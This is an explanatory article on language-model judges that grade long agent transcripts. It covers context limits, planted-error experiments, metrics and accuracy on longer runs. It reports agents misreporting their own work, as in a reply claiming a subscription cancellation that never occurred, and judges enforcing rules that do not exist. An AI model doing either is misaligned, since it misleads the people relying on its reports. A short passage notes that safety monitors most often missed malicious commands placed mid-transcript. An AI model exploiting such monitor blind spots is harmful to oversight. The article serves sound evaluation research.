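# Long transcripts and the context limits of language-model judges

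## What does a language-model judge read, and how long can it be?

A language-model judge is a language model used to grade, compare or find faults in another model's work. Researchers first used such judges on chatbots, where the judge reads one question and one reply. Agents give the judge much more to read. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line, and it may take a hundred actions to finish a task. The record of such a run can be as long as a short novel. The judge has to reach its verdict from that record, or from whatever part of it the developer provides, and the one line where the work went wrong may be anywhere in it.

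Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares language-model judges with two older ways of grading, code and human experts. Code that runs tests or queries a database is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it misgrades an agent that reaches a correct result in a way the programmer did not foresee. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. A judge can grade open-ended work at scale, though its verdicts can vary between calls and need calibration against human graders.

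Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, measured the trade-off by comparing experts' labels for 1,302 runs by web agents with the verdicts of the benchmark's official rules and of 12 judges. The rules recognised only 56% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. The best judge, built on the 2024 model GPT-4o, recognised 83%, but about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed, compared with about one in six for the rules.

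### What a transcript contains

A transcript is the full text record of a dialogue or an agent run, including the messages, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. Authors also call it a *trace*, or a *trajectory* to emphasize that the run is an ordered series of steps. The transcript differs from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may tell the customer at the end that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

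A step is one unit of a trajectory: the agent's reasoning, its action and the response it got. Lù and colleagues write a web agent's run as

*o*₁, (*r*₁, *a*₁), *o*₂, (*r*₂, *a*₂), …, *o*ₙ

where each *o* is an observation of the browser, *r* is the agent's reasoning and *a* is the action that produces the next observation. One observation holds a screenshot and two text versions of the whole page, so the environment can easily supply more of the text than the agent does. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, saw the same lopsidedness in a working system at Huawei, where a few calls, such as log queries, returned very large outputs and the other steps stayed short.

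In the short, invented run below, a customer of an online shop wants to return the blue lamp from a recent order, keep the green one, and get the refund on their card.

| Step | The agent's reasoning and action | The response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs the account; looks it up by e-mail address | One recent order, number 5120 |
| 2 | Needs the contents; opens order 5120 | Item 881, blue lamp, $40; item 882, green lamp, $40 |
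| 3 | Means to return the blue lamp; opens a return for item 882 | Return R-17 is open |
| 4 | Owes the customer $40; refunds it to the card under R-17 | Refund accepted |
| 5 | The customer needs a label; e-mails one for R-17 | Label sent |
| 6 | Sees nothing left to do; tells the customer that the blue lamp's return is open, the $40 is on its way and the label is in the inbox | The customer says thank you |

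The error is in step 3, where the agent entered the number of the green lamp. No tool reported a fault. The lamps cost the same, so the refund amount is correct, and the closing message is identical to that of a correct run. A reader can tell that the shop now expects the wrong lamp only by comparing the item number in step 3 with the list in step 2, and both with the request.

Quiet errors like this occur in real test runs. In one run that Phan and colleagues reproduce, a simulated customer wanted to cancel only the garden hose in an order. The agent offered to do so, but its tool could only cancel whole orders, and at step 33 the agent mistakenly cancelled the entire order.

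The developer also decides which part or version of the transcript the judge is shown, which is called the judge's view. One judge that Lù and colleagues tested got the agent's thoughts and actions but only the last state of the browser; another got a second model's summary of how the pages changed. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gave one judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and nobody could find the mistake about the lamps from those alone.

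### What people ask of judges

A judge's simplest task is to decide whether a run passed or failed. Lù and colleagues asked their judges whether the agent reached its goal, and also whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects and whether it repeated actions without making progress.

A judge can also rate a single transcript on its own, using a fixed scale, which is called pointwise judging. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must write out its reasoning first and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Many developers break the score into a rubric, a list of statements to check. For a refund conversation, Anthropic suggests that the judge check, among other things, that the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The lamp run could do well on both. It could also pass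 the code-based checks in the same example, which require a resolved ticket and a refund of no more than $100.

In pairwise judging, the judge reads two transcripts and picks the better one. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes this as the standard approach for agent trajectories. The judge doesn't have to apply a scale consistently across thousands of runs, but its input is about twice as long as when it scores one transcript at a time. The choice of format also depends on how the verdict will be used. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise ranking is central to collecting preferences, whereas reward modelling and rubric-based grading need absolute scores.

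Saying where a run went wrong is harder than any of these. The judge in *Counsel* (2026) takes one step at a time and returns a short critique with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the step contains an error. It sees only what the agent could see at that moment. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) requires more of its judge, which goes through computer-use runs of up to hundreds of steps and marks, for every step, which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the agent made progress on it or completed it.

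The judge may instead have to name the single step that made the agent fail. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls a step decisive if replacing it with a correct action, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it going properly, would have turned failure into success. The critical error step is the earliest decisive one. In the lamp run it is step 3, the only candidate. In 50 real failed runs, however, the paper's annotators counted 381 errors, an average of more than seven per run. Of the 331 that were not critical, the agents later repaired 205. A judge that stops at the first mistake it notices will therefore often name the wrong step.

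Developers combine these verdicts from many runs into test scores, which they use to compare models or, as OpenAI suggests for its trace-grading tool, to find out whether a change to an agent has made it worse. They also use verdicts to choose runs good enough to serve as examples for training another model. Verdicts can also act as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. If a judge passes the lamp run during this training, it rewards the agent for a return the agent got wrong, as well as making any score based on that verdict less accurate. The judge may also have to read thousands of transcripts in one training run, at a price per token.

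### Tokens, windows and the size of real transcripts

Language models read text as tokens, which Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, describes as the smallest building blocks, such as part of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the transcript shares this window with the instructions, the tool definitions, any images, and everything the model writes in response, including its reasoning. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict therefore leaves less room for the transcript. The window of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000.

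Windows of about that size are now common. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million tokens, and Google's *Long context* gives one million or more for many Gemini models. For comparison, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages of text, by the estimate in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

The figures below show how much of that context a transcript needs. They all come from failed runs that researchers collected to test judges, so they may not be typical of successful runs.

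| Runs | What the agents do | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Several agents share web, file and coding tasks | 9,185 to 360,899 characters, mean 82,607 | Phan and colleagues |
| τ-retail | Customer service for a shop | 20,009 to 76,475 characters, mean 35,870 | Phan and colleagues |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | mean 29.3 steps | Qi and colleagues |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a simulation | mean 60 steps | Qi and colleagues |
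| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to large software projects | mean 119.7 steps | Qi and colleagues |

Step counts from different sources aren't always comparable. In the garden-hose run, the agent's offer is step 31, the customer's answer is step 32, and the agent's tool call is step 33. Other researchers would count an action and the response to it as one step.

Character counts give only a rough estimate of token counts. Phan and colleagues capped the transcript at 50,000 characters, and the largest inputs to their GPT-5-mini judge were about 16,000 tokens, or about three characters per token. At that rate, the average Magentic-One transcript is under 30,000 tokens long and the longest is about 120,000, which is about an eighth of a million-token window. But some traces in TRAIL, a collection of annotated agent logs, exceed the context windows of some models.

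### Two different limits

If a transcript does not fit in the context window, the failure is at least easy to notice. Anthropic's API, for instance, returns an error when the input is larger than the window, and the developer then has to cut, summarise or split the transcript.

A judge may read a transcript poorly even when it fits in the context window. No error message appears, and the judge returns a verdict in the usual format, with no sign that it rests on only part of the evidence. Anthropic warns customers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect nicknamed "context rot". The longest input a model can use reliably is called its effective context, and it is often shorter than the context window.

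Two older works shaped the idea. They are now of historical interest because the models they tested are long out of date.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. With 20 passages, an input of only about 3,000 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it came last. It got 56.1% right with no passages at all, so having the answer in the middle of the input did not help it. The size of the effect varied between models, and Claude-1.3 lost only about four points, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a context window four times as large scored almost the same as the original at each position.

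The same researchers also tested simple lookup, asking models to find a random string in a list of up to 300 pairs and return the other half of its pair. Several models again did worst when the pair was in the middle. Putting the query both before and after the data almost eliminated this problem, but it hardly changed the results on the Wikipedia questions.

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, turned to length. At the time developers liked to show off long windows with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model for it. Nearly every model passed. RULER adds harder versions with several needles or with decoys, and three further kinds of task:

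- tracing a chain of variables, where X2 takes its value from X1 and X3 from X2, and the model must list every name that shares a value
- picking out the most frequent words in a long list
- answering questions with irrelevant passages mixed in.

The researchers ran 17 models on 13 such tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They set the pass mark at 85.6%, the score of a small model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. A model's effective length was the longest input at which it still beat that mark. GPT-4, with a window of 128,000 tokens, had an effective length of 64,000, and its average score fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000. One variant of Llama 3 had a claimed window of a million tokens but an effective length of 16,000. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed above the mark at every length tested.

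The pass mark is a convention, and a stricter one would have lowered every figure. Hsieh and colleagues also warn that their tasks are artificial and that they had not shown how well the scores predict performance on realistic ones. The results do show that effective context depends on the task as well as the model, since the same models that found a single needle almost perfectly did much worse on the other tasks.

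Neither work tested a model as a judge. The needle test specifies what to find, but a judge has to decide whether anything went wrong without that hint. To mark the lamp run as failed, it must connect the word "blue" in the request with item 881 in step 2, and then detect that step 3 has 882. This is closer to tracing variables than to looking up a sentence. The three facts are close together in a six-step run, but in a run of 120 steps, whole web pages and log files may separate them.

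## How do planted errors show what a judge misses, and does their position matter?

To measure what a judge misses, researchers need transcripts with known errors. Experts can label real runs, but even they overlook errors. Researchers can instead plant an error in a correct run and check whether the judge flags it. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which software engineers put known defects into a program to see whether its tests detect them.

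### The experiment step by step

Suppose the agent in the lamp run had made no mistakes and had opened a return for item 881, the blue lamp, in step 3. An error-insertion experiment on that run would go as follows.

1. The researchers confirm that the run is correct. It becomes the clean parent.
2. They change one step, here by replacing 881 with 882 in step 3.
3. They replay the remaining steps in a fresh copy of the shop's system, so that every later response fits the change.
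4. They give the judge the clean parent and the faulty copy in separate calls, with the same instructions, and record whether it flags each one.
5. They repeat this with other errors, at other positions and in transcripts of other lengths.

If the clean parent contained an unnoticed error, a judge that correctly flagged it would be scored as raising a false alarm. Mohammadi avoided this by using a script that follows the shop's written procedure in every case. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started mostly from real runs by agents that work with patients' electronic records, and kept only those that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter set of rules. Ghafouri also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the judges were reacting to errors and not just to any change.

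The replay prevents another kind of false result. If the researchers changed the item number but kept the old responses, a later response might still name the blue lamp. That contradiction would not occur in a real run, and the judge could use it to find the error.

The effect of an error's position is hard to test because moving the error also changes its surroundings. A wrong item number in step 3 may turn up again in every later response, while the same mistake in the last step appears only once. A judge that detects more early errors may just have had more chances to notice them. A fairer test would use a run with many similar steps. For example, a customer might return 20 items, and the agent would get one item number wrong in the first, tenth or last return. To test the effect of length, researchers would add more correct returns around the faulty one.

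### Why recall is not enough

Three measures summarise the results:

recall = flagged faulty copies ÷ all faulty copies

false-alarm rate = flagged clean runs ÷ all clean runs

paired discrimination, Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) ÷ *n*

*n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, and *b*₀₁ the number in which it flags only the clean parent. Pairs in which it flags both or neither add nothing to the difference. Δ is therefore the flag rate on the faulty copies minus the flag rate on their clean parents.

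Suppose a judge ignores the content and flags 70% of transcripts at random. Given 100 pairs, it flags about 70 of the faulty copies, so its recall is 70%, but it also flags about 70 of the clean parents. It flags only the faulty copy in about 21 pairs (100 × 0.7 × 0.3) and only the clean parent in about 21 others, so Δ is zero. The table compares this judge with two other imaginary judges.

| Judge | Flags both | Flags only the faulty copy | Flags only the clean parent | Flags neither | Recall | False-alarm rate | Δ |
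|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 70% at random | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Detects most errors | 3 | 67 | 2 | 28 | 70% | 5% | 0.65 |

The first and third judges have the same recall, but only the third can tell errors from correct text. Ranking by recall alone would put the judge that flags everything at the top.

Planted errors can test pairwise judging too. *BabelJudge* lists nine ways to damage a correct trajectory. Five corrupt tool calls by changing the value of an argument, removing a required argument, adding a meaningless one, swapping the tool for another or inserting a call to a tool that does not exist. Three others drop an intermediate step, alter a tool's response or cut the run off halfway. The ninth repeats steps unnecessarily, which makes the damaged trajectory longer and so tests whether the judge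 favours length. The judge sees the original and the damaged version together, in both orders, and should prefer the original each time. This is probably easier than grading one transcript alone, because the judge can compare the two to find the error. The published results cover only text answers, with one small judge, so they do not show how well judges do on the damaged trajectories.

### What a judge of the final reply detects

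Mohammadi's experiment simulated a customer-support desk. The agent has seven tools and must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the customer is eligible, either refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case on, and then reply. The refund tool works even if the agent never checked eligibility, so the agent can break the procedure without getting an error message.

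The test set has 400 trajectories, with 100 clean and 50 for each of six types of fault. The table shows two judges built on the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5 14B. One got only the request and the final reply, while the other got the whole transcript and an instruction to check each step against the procedure.

| Fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only judge: recall | Δ | Step-checking judge: recall | Δ |
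|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
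| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, and the step-checking judge flagged none. For the first four types of fault, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty copy as for its clean parent, and it gave the same verdict in all 151 pairs where it judged both. Its recall of 34% to 76% therefore reflected a tendency to flag certain kinds of reply, whether or not the run contained a fault.

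That habit explains why recall differed so much between fault types. The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds and 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, but it flagged no correct run in which the item was non-refundable, the refund period had expired or the order belonged to someone else. Mohammadi could plant a wrong amount only in cases with a restocking fee, where the judge raised many false alarms anyway. The judge detected these faults by a margin of zero when each fault is compared with its own parent. Subtracting its overall false-alarm rate of 33% from its 76% recall would misleadingly suggest a margin of 43 points.

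When Mohammadi later repeated the test on the same input with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the same judge's recall on these four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ was again zero. A developer who tracked only recall would have concluded that the judge had become much worse at detecting these faults, but it had never detected them.

The study had three other judges:

- A set of eight fixed rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, with no false alarms. No rule required the agent to read the policy, and none examined the wording of the reply.
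- An 8-billion-parameter model, with the same step-checking instructions as the 14B model, flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories. Its recall was 99%, its false-alarm rate was 100%, and its Δ was slightly below zero.
- A majority vote over three samples from the step-checking 14B judge took three times as long and had a recall of 84%, compared with 86% for a single pass.

The step-checking judge missed most of the invented promises, although they were in plain view. Mohammadi used four such sentences. The judge flagged the one about a voucher all eight times, but the other three only once in 42 cases. In one run, the reply said that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere else in the transcript. The judge found that all six steps followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In most of the cases it missed, the judge's explanation discusses the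 reply, so it did not simply skip it.

### An error outside the view

The zeros in the table do not depend on the model. Write *V*(τ) for the view that a judge gets of a faulty transcript τ, and τ₀ for the clean parent. If the planted error leaves the view unchanged, then

*V*(τ) = *V*(τ₀), so P(flag | τ) = P(flag | τ₀), and the expected Δ is 0.

A better model or a longer chain of reasoning cannot solve this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases. The same is true when a transcript has been cut or summarised in a way that leaves out the error. The argument does not apply to a judge that can look things up, for instance by querying the shop's database.

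A judge can detect an error that its view contains but may still miss it, as the 8B judge did. A judge's instructions also affect what it catches. When Mohammadi gave the 14B judge all the steps but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to, Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.69 on the faults that left the reply unchanged. The judge still caught every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but it caught only 32 of the 50 requests about invented products and only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy.

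Ghafouri tested the effect of the view on a larger scale, with 416 faulty copies, eight types of clinical error and six judges. The errors included orders for the wrong patient, tenfold dosing errors and skipped laboratory checks. The judges got four views, each adding to the one before. The figures below are averages over the six judges, all instructed to check each step.

| What the judge gets | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | False-alarm rate |
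|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| + the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| + the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| + the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The system's responses made the biggest difference to false alarms, which fell from 39% to 7%. Without them, a judge can see that the agent ordered potassium but not whether the patient's potassium was low. The agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered Δ by 0.18 when the agent misreported a value from the record. Developers who shorten transcripts by dropping the tool outputs, usually the longest part, may therefore be removing the most useful evidence.

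Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch even with the full transcript, with a Δ of 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations that judges gave when they wrongly passed a run. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but did not treat this as grounds for a flag.

When errors are rare, many of even a good judge's flags are false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's flags would be correct. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if one run in 20 were faulty, nearly half of its flags would be on clean runs.

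These two experiments use short transcripts. Mohammadi's correct runs have six steps, and Ghafouri's agents had at most eight rounds to finish a task. The perfect scores on four fault types show that a modest model can check a short procedure line by line, but not that it could do so over 120 steps.

In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used longer material: 318 customer-service dialogues, averaging 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations of company guidelines. They planted the violations by giving a simulated agent altered guidelines to follow. The judge got the original guidelines and had to identify which one applied at each turn and whether the agent had broken it. Across three industries, GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the violations and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 91% to 95%. But GPT-5 got every turn right in only 28% to 47% of dialogues, and Gemini 3 Pro in 49% to 57%.

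Part of that gap is arithmetic, since a judge that is right on 92% of turns, with independent errors, would get all of 17 turns right only about 24% of the time. Yang and colleagues also made the violations hard to detect by favoring ones that another model acting as judge had missed. On correct turns, GPT-5 sometimes enforced rules that did not exist, such as exact wording, while on faulty turns it accepted near misses, such as an agent that kept talking when it should have transferred the customer to a person.

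### Early, middle or late

There is little direct evidence on whether position matters. None of the experiments above moves the same error through a long transcript and measures how often a judge detects it. In Mohammadi's runs, the wrong lookups are always in the third step, the wrong refund amounts in the fifth and the invented promises in the sixth. The low score on invented promises could reflect their position at the end, although the difference between the four sentences suggests that wording matters more. Yang and colleagues pool violations from all parts of a dialogue.

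The closest test comes from safety monitoring. *Classifier context rot* moved a planted malicious command through long transcripts of coding agents and found that models missed it most often in the middle, though less so when they reasoned before answering. However, a malicious command is out of place anywhere in a transcript, unlike a wrong item number, which looks like any other. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured timing instead, as the share of detected harmful runs in which the monitor raised the alarm within three steps of the first harmful step.

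The remaining evidence comes from other tasks, and it conflicts. In *Lost in the Middle*, models were worst at using a passage in the middle of their input. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) asked models to find security flaws in program files. In one experiment, they moved the same flawed lines to different places in files of different sizes. For all three kinds of flaw tested, the models instead tended to miss flaws near the end of the larger files. The newest model tested was GPT-4o, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

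*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested whether models given a list of instructions were more likely to neglect those in the middle, and found no consistent pattern across models.

Of these tasks, searching for security flaws is the most like judging, because the models knew what kind of flaw to look for but had to read the whole file to find out whether it was there. If judging is similar enough, a judge won't necessarily miss the most in the middle of a transcript. But one experiment with old models on program code is a poor basis for predicting results on agent transcripts, and the position where a judge misses the most may well vary with the model and the task.

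Researchers could settle much of this with a design already routine in retrieval research. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) places the document that holds the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last among 20, with 500 questions in each language. To test judges, researchers could plant the same error at five such positions in a long run and report Δ for each. They would need to record separately whether the judge flags the error and how many points it deducts, because a judge could flag early and late errors equally often but deduct more points for the late ones.

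### Planted errors and real ones

A judge's high score on planted errors is useful only if real errors resemble them. Mohammadi checked this by letting Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 cases itself. The rule checker and a check of the final outcome found errors in 13 of these runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of these 13 early stops, compared with 44 of 50 planted ones in a rerun of the main experiment. It also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the rule checker had passed.

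The judge caught 88% of the planted early stops and 46% of the real ones, although both belong to the same category. The planted runs ended with the agent saying it was looking into the matter, which plainly leaves the request open. In the seven real cases that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote something that read like a resolution. On the real runs, the reply-only judge flagged more of the failures, 11 of 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 other runs. The numbers are small, and the same model played both agent and judge.

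Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the agent's own mistakes in a working product that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People read the full transcripts of test conversations, each with five to nine customer turns, and looked for recurring problems. In one batch they confirmed nine such patterns, and the automated check had caught two of them (22%). With only nine patterns, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the automated check had caught none.

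Those figures describe the whole pipeline, not just the judge. The judge scores each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and can add a note about a suspected bug. A separate check, which does not use the judge's scores or notes, fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, gives no response or breaks a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes on 125. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. The judge scored 113 of those as brand voice problems, the nearest heading available, and none of them caused a conversation to fail.

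The 22% is therefore a poor estimate of what the judge can detect, nor do its notes provide a better one. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, but without a rate for the clean parents to compare this with, it doesn't show detection any more than the 70% rate of the judge that flags at random. Zhang and colleagues also had two people label 80 test conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. If these conversations were similar to the 220, either many of the judge's notes were false alarms or both people missed many defects. To tell which, someone would have to compare the notes with human labels for each conversation.

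Researchers can make planted errors more realistic by modelling them on real ones. In *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 successful runs by teams of agents, along with human-annotated examples of real failures, and had it insert similar errors into the successful runs. Four experts then read an equal mix of planted and real errors and judged 47.1% of the planted ones to be real. That rate means the experts were close to guessing only if they also judged about half of the real errors to be real.

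Even lifelike planted errors may not occur in the same proportions as natural ones. Mohammadi planted six types equally often, but the checks found only one of them, the early stop, in the agent's own runs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of research agents with planted faults, cautions that strong results on such faults do not by themselves justify using a judge in medicine, law or finance, and recommends further tests on naturally occurring errors.

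### Why error rates do not carry over to other agents

Once researchers know a judge's error rates, they can use them to correct its scores. Let *s* be the share of successful runs that the judge passes, *t* the share of failed runs that it fails, and θ the agent's true success rate. The judge then passes a share *p* of all the agent's runs, where

*p* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)(1 − *t*).

Solving for θ gives the corrected success rate:

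θ = (*p* + *t* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1).

The usual practice is to measure *s* and *t* once, on a sample of labelled runs, and to apply them to every agent. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show what goes wrong if the judge's accuracy depends on the transcript. Call the rates from the labelled sample *s*₀ and *t*₀, and the judge's actual rates on a new agent's runs *s*\* and *t*\*. With plenty of data, the corrected score is still off by

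bias = [θ(*s*\* − *s*₀) + (1 − θ)(*t*₀ − *t*\*)] ÷ (*s*₀ + *t*₀ − 1).

In an invented example of the effect, the labelled sample consists of short runs, on which *s*₀ is 84% and *t*₀ is 90%. Agent A also produces short runs. Agent B succeeds more often but takes many more steps, and the judge recognises only half of its successes.

| | Agent A, short runs | Agent B, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 60% |
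| Successful runs that the judge passes | 84% | 50% |
| Failed runs that the judge fails | 90% | 90% |
| All runs that the judge passes | 47% | 34% |
| Corrected success rate | 50% | 32% |

The correction is exact for agent A and 28 points too low for agent B, so the better agent ranks second. This can happen even if the judge doesn't know which agent it is grading, as long as the agents write different kinds of transcript.

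In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. A majority vote over repeated calls is not a reliable fix, because if the judge is usually wrong about a certain kind of transcript, the majority will be wrong even more often. Having people label a random sample of the runs under evaluation, and adjusting the judge's scores accordingly, kept the largest bias below 0.3 points.

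Ameur and colleagues motivate the problem with figures from *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, the collection of expert-labelled web-agent runs. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third, which includes runs that hit the step limit. Ameur and colleagues took these numbers from an earlier analysis without repeating it. They caution that length alone may not be the cause, since long runs may involve harder tasks or different kinds of failure.

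Error rates from planted faults have the same weakness. A judge's recall on six-step runs, with each type of fault equally common, may be very different from its recall on an agent that takes 100 steps and mostly fails in one particular way. Anyone who wants to correct that agent's scores for the judge's errors needs labelled examples from the agent's own transcripts, including the long ones.

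## How far does accuracy fall as transcripts grow?

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, judges recognised far fewer successes among the longest web-agent runs than among the shortest. In three benchmarks from 2026, newer judges were also less accurate on longer runs, whether they had to name the step that made a run fail, choose the better of two runs, or label every step. It is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from length itself, because long runs also contain more mistakes, often come from harder tasks, and are harder for human annotators to judge.

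### Naming the critical step

Qi and colleagues asked seven models to find the critical error step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Each model got the task, the run and the fact that the run had failed, but no correct answer or test results. They measured exact-step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which the model names the same step as the annotators, with no credit for the step just before or after.

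The 869 failed runs come from three collections. Qi and colleagues built one of them, TrajErrBench, from 400 customer-service runs and 86 coding runs. The others are AgentDebugBench and Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*

| Runs | Number | Mean steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of the seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When: web and file questions, automatically designed teams of agents | 126 | 8.7 | 46.8% | 39.8% |
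| AgentDebugBench: web and file questions (GAIA) | 49 | 28.7 | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| TrajErrBench: customer service (τ²-Bench) | 400 | 29.3 | 45.3% | 45.7% |
| Who&When: web and file questions, Magentic-One | 58 | 51.6 | 27.6% | 18.0% |
| AgentDebugBench: online shopping (WebShop) | 50 | 51.8 | 24.0% | 22.3% |
| AgentDebugBench: household tasks (ALFWorld) | 100 | 60.0 | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| TrajErrBench: coding (SWE-Bench Pro) | 86 | 119.7 | 17.4% | 14.0% |

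Claude Opus 4.6 named the exact step in 46.8% of the shortest runs and 17.4% of the longest. The figure for the longest runs is based on only 86 runs, 15 of them correct, so its 95% interval spans about 11% to 27%. That is still well below the interval for the shortest runs, 38% to 56%.

Between those extremes, accuracy falls unevenly. Six of the seven judges were more accurate on the 29-step customer-service runs than on the runs of about 9 steps. The GAIA runs are as long as the customer-service runs, but average accuracy on them is 16 points lower. Opus 4.6 was least accurate on the household tasks, which are half as long as the coding runs. Accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the kind of run.

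The two Who&When sets allow a somewhat fairer comparison because their questions come from the same two benchmarks. Average accuracy falls from 39.8% on the short transcripts to 18.0% on the long ones. But the sets also differ in their agents. An algorithm designed a new team of agents for each short run, while the long runs all come from Magentic-One, a single hand-built team.

Exact-step accuracy also counts near misses as wrong. When Qi and colleagues also accepted any of the three steps before the critical one, Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 10% to 36% on the household tasks, but only from 17.4% to 19.8% on the coding runs, a gain of two runs. On this looser measure, the household tasks no longer look harder than coding runs twice their length. Answers slightly after the critical step still count as wrong.

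The judges did not read all of these runs in full, because Qi and colleagues cut every step to 2,048 characters and capped every run at 16,384 tokens. At about three characters per token, an average run in the shortest set needs at most 6,000 tokens with its steps shortened, which is well within the cap, but an average coding run could need up to 82,000. The judges may therefore have received a much smaller share of the long runs, in some cases without the critical step, so the 17.4% does not measure how well Opus 4.6 reads 120 complete steps.

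Raising the limit on each step did not improve average accuracy, which was 26.0% with 2,048 characters per step, 20.0% with 4,096 and 24.7% with 8,192. If the cap on the whole run stayed in place, though, longer steps would have left room for fewer steps, so this test cannot show how accurate a judge would be with the full transcript.

### Choosing the better of two runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise judges on Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of agent runs. Both runs in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools. About 70% of the runs are unaltered, and most of the others contain a planted flaw, such as a dropped budget limit or a failed call repeated without changes. A panel of models chose the better run in each pair, and people audited 291 pairs. Pairwise judges saw every pair in both orders, so guessing would score 50%.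 The best pairwise judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% over the benchmark's seven categories.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. It fell most steeply for the pairwise judges. Wang and colleagues also tested scalar reward models, which read one run at a time and return a single number, and these declined more gradually. They suggest the likely reason is that a pairwise judge has to take in two runs at once.

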